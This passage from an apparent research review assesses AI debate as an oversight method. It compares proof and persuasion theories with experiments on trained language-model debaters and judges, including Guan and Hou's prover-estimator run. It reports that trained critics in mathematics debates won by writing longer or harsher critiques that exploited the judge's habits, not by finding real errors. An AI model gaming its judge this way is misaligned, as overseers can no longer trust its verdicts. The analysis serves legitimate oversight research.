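| Each side finds a nearly optimal reply to the other | The prover barely changed |
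| The oracle is reliable | Noisy verdicts meant that rewards only weakly reflected correctness |

The experiment violated all four assumptions, so it can't show whether the protocol works when they hold. Guan and Hou agree that it doesn't refute the theory, but they argue that the failures are structural and not simply a result of using small models. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The main run had at most 100 batches, so the smallest prover received no more than about 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 batches. The debates were also shallow, and none tested deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment provides no evidence about obfuscated arguments.

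The training also differed from the game in the theory, where the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The estimator learned directly from the oracle's verdicts, so it was solving a forecasting problem instead of playing against an opponent.

### How the predictions fared

The table compares the main findings with what each theory predicts.

| Finding | Did the proof models predict it? | Did the persuasion models predict it? |
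|---|---|---|
| With a hidden story, better debaters make judges more accurate | Partly, because the judge can rely on checked quotations | Yes |
| Hearing both sides matters more than hearing replies | No | Yes |
| Lone consultants quote less as they improve | They make no prediction | Only if the judge is credulous |
| An opponent keeps a mathematics judge reliable for longer | Yes | No |
| A rebuttal helps a weak judge but not a stronger one | Yes | No |
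| A longer or harsher critique wins | No | No |
| A better critic makes no detectable difference | No, but the test was imprecise | They make no prediction |
| Small networks learn some protocols and not others of equal theoretical power | No | They make no prediction |

Persuasion models were designed for judges who lack evidence and proof models for judges who lack skill, and each predicts debaters' behavior better in the case it was designed for. Neither reliably predicts how debaters will win over a judge with exploitable habits.

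Even this score rests on little evidence. The persuasion models' successes come from a single reading task and language models from 2024 or earlier. The proof models' successes come mainly from one set of experiments on mathematics, where answers are unusually clear-cut. In 2025, Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You trained language models as senders in games based on Bayesian persuasion, but those senders had no opponent. None of the studies with trained debaters tested whether free checks can make a judge less accurate.

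The failures also have different causes. Guan and Hou's prover failed to learn, and the judge of Python programs learned from a skewed set of examples. Better training might fix both problems. But in the mathematics debates, the critics learned very successfully. The judge rewarded them more for writing at length or attacking every solution than for identifying real errors. The theorems remain valid, but their assumption about the judge was false. More training against the same judge would probably have made these critics better at misleading it.
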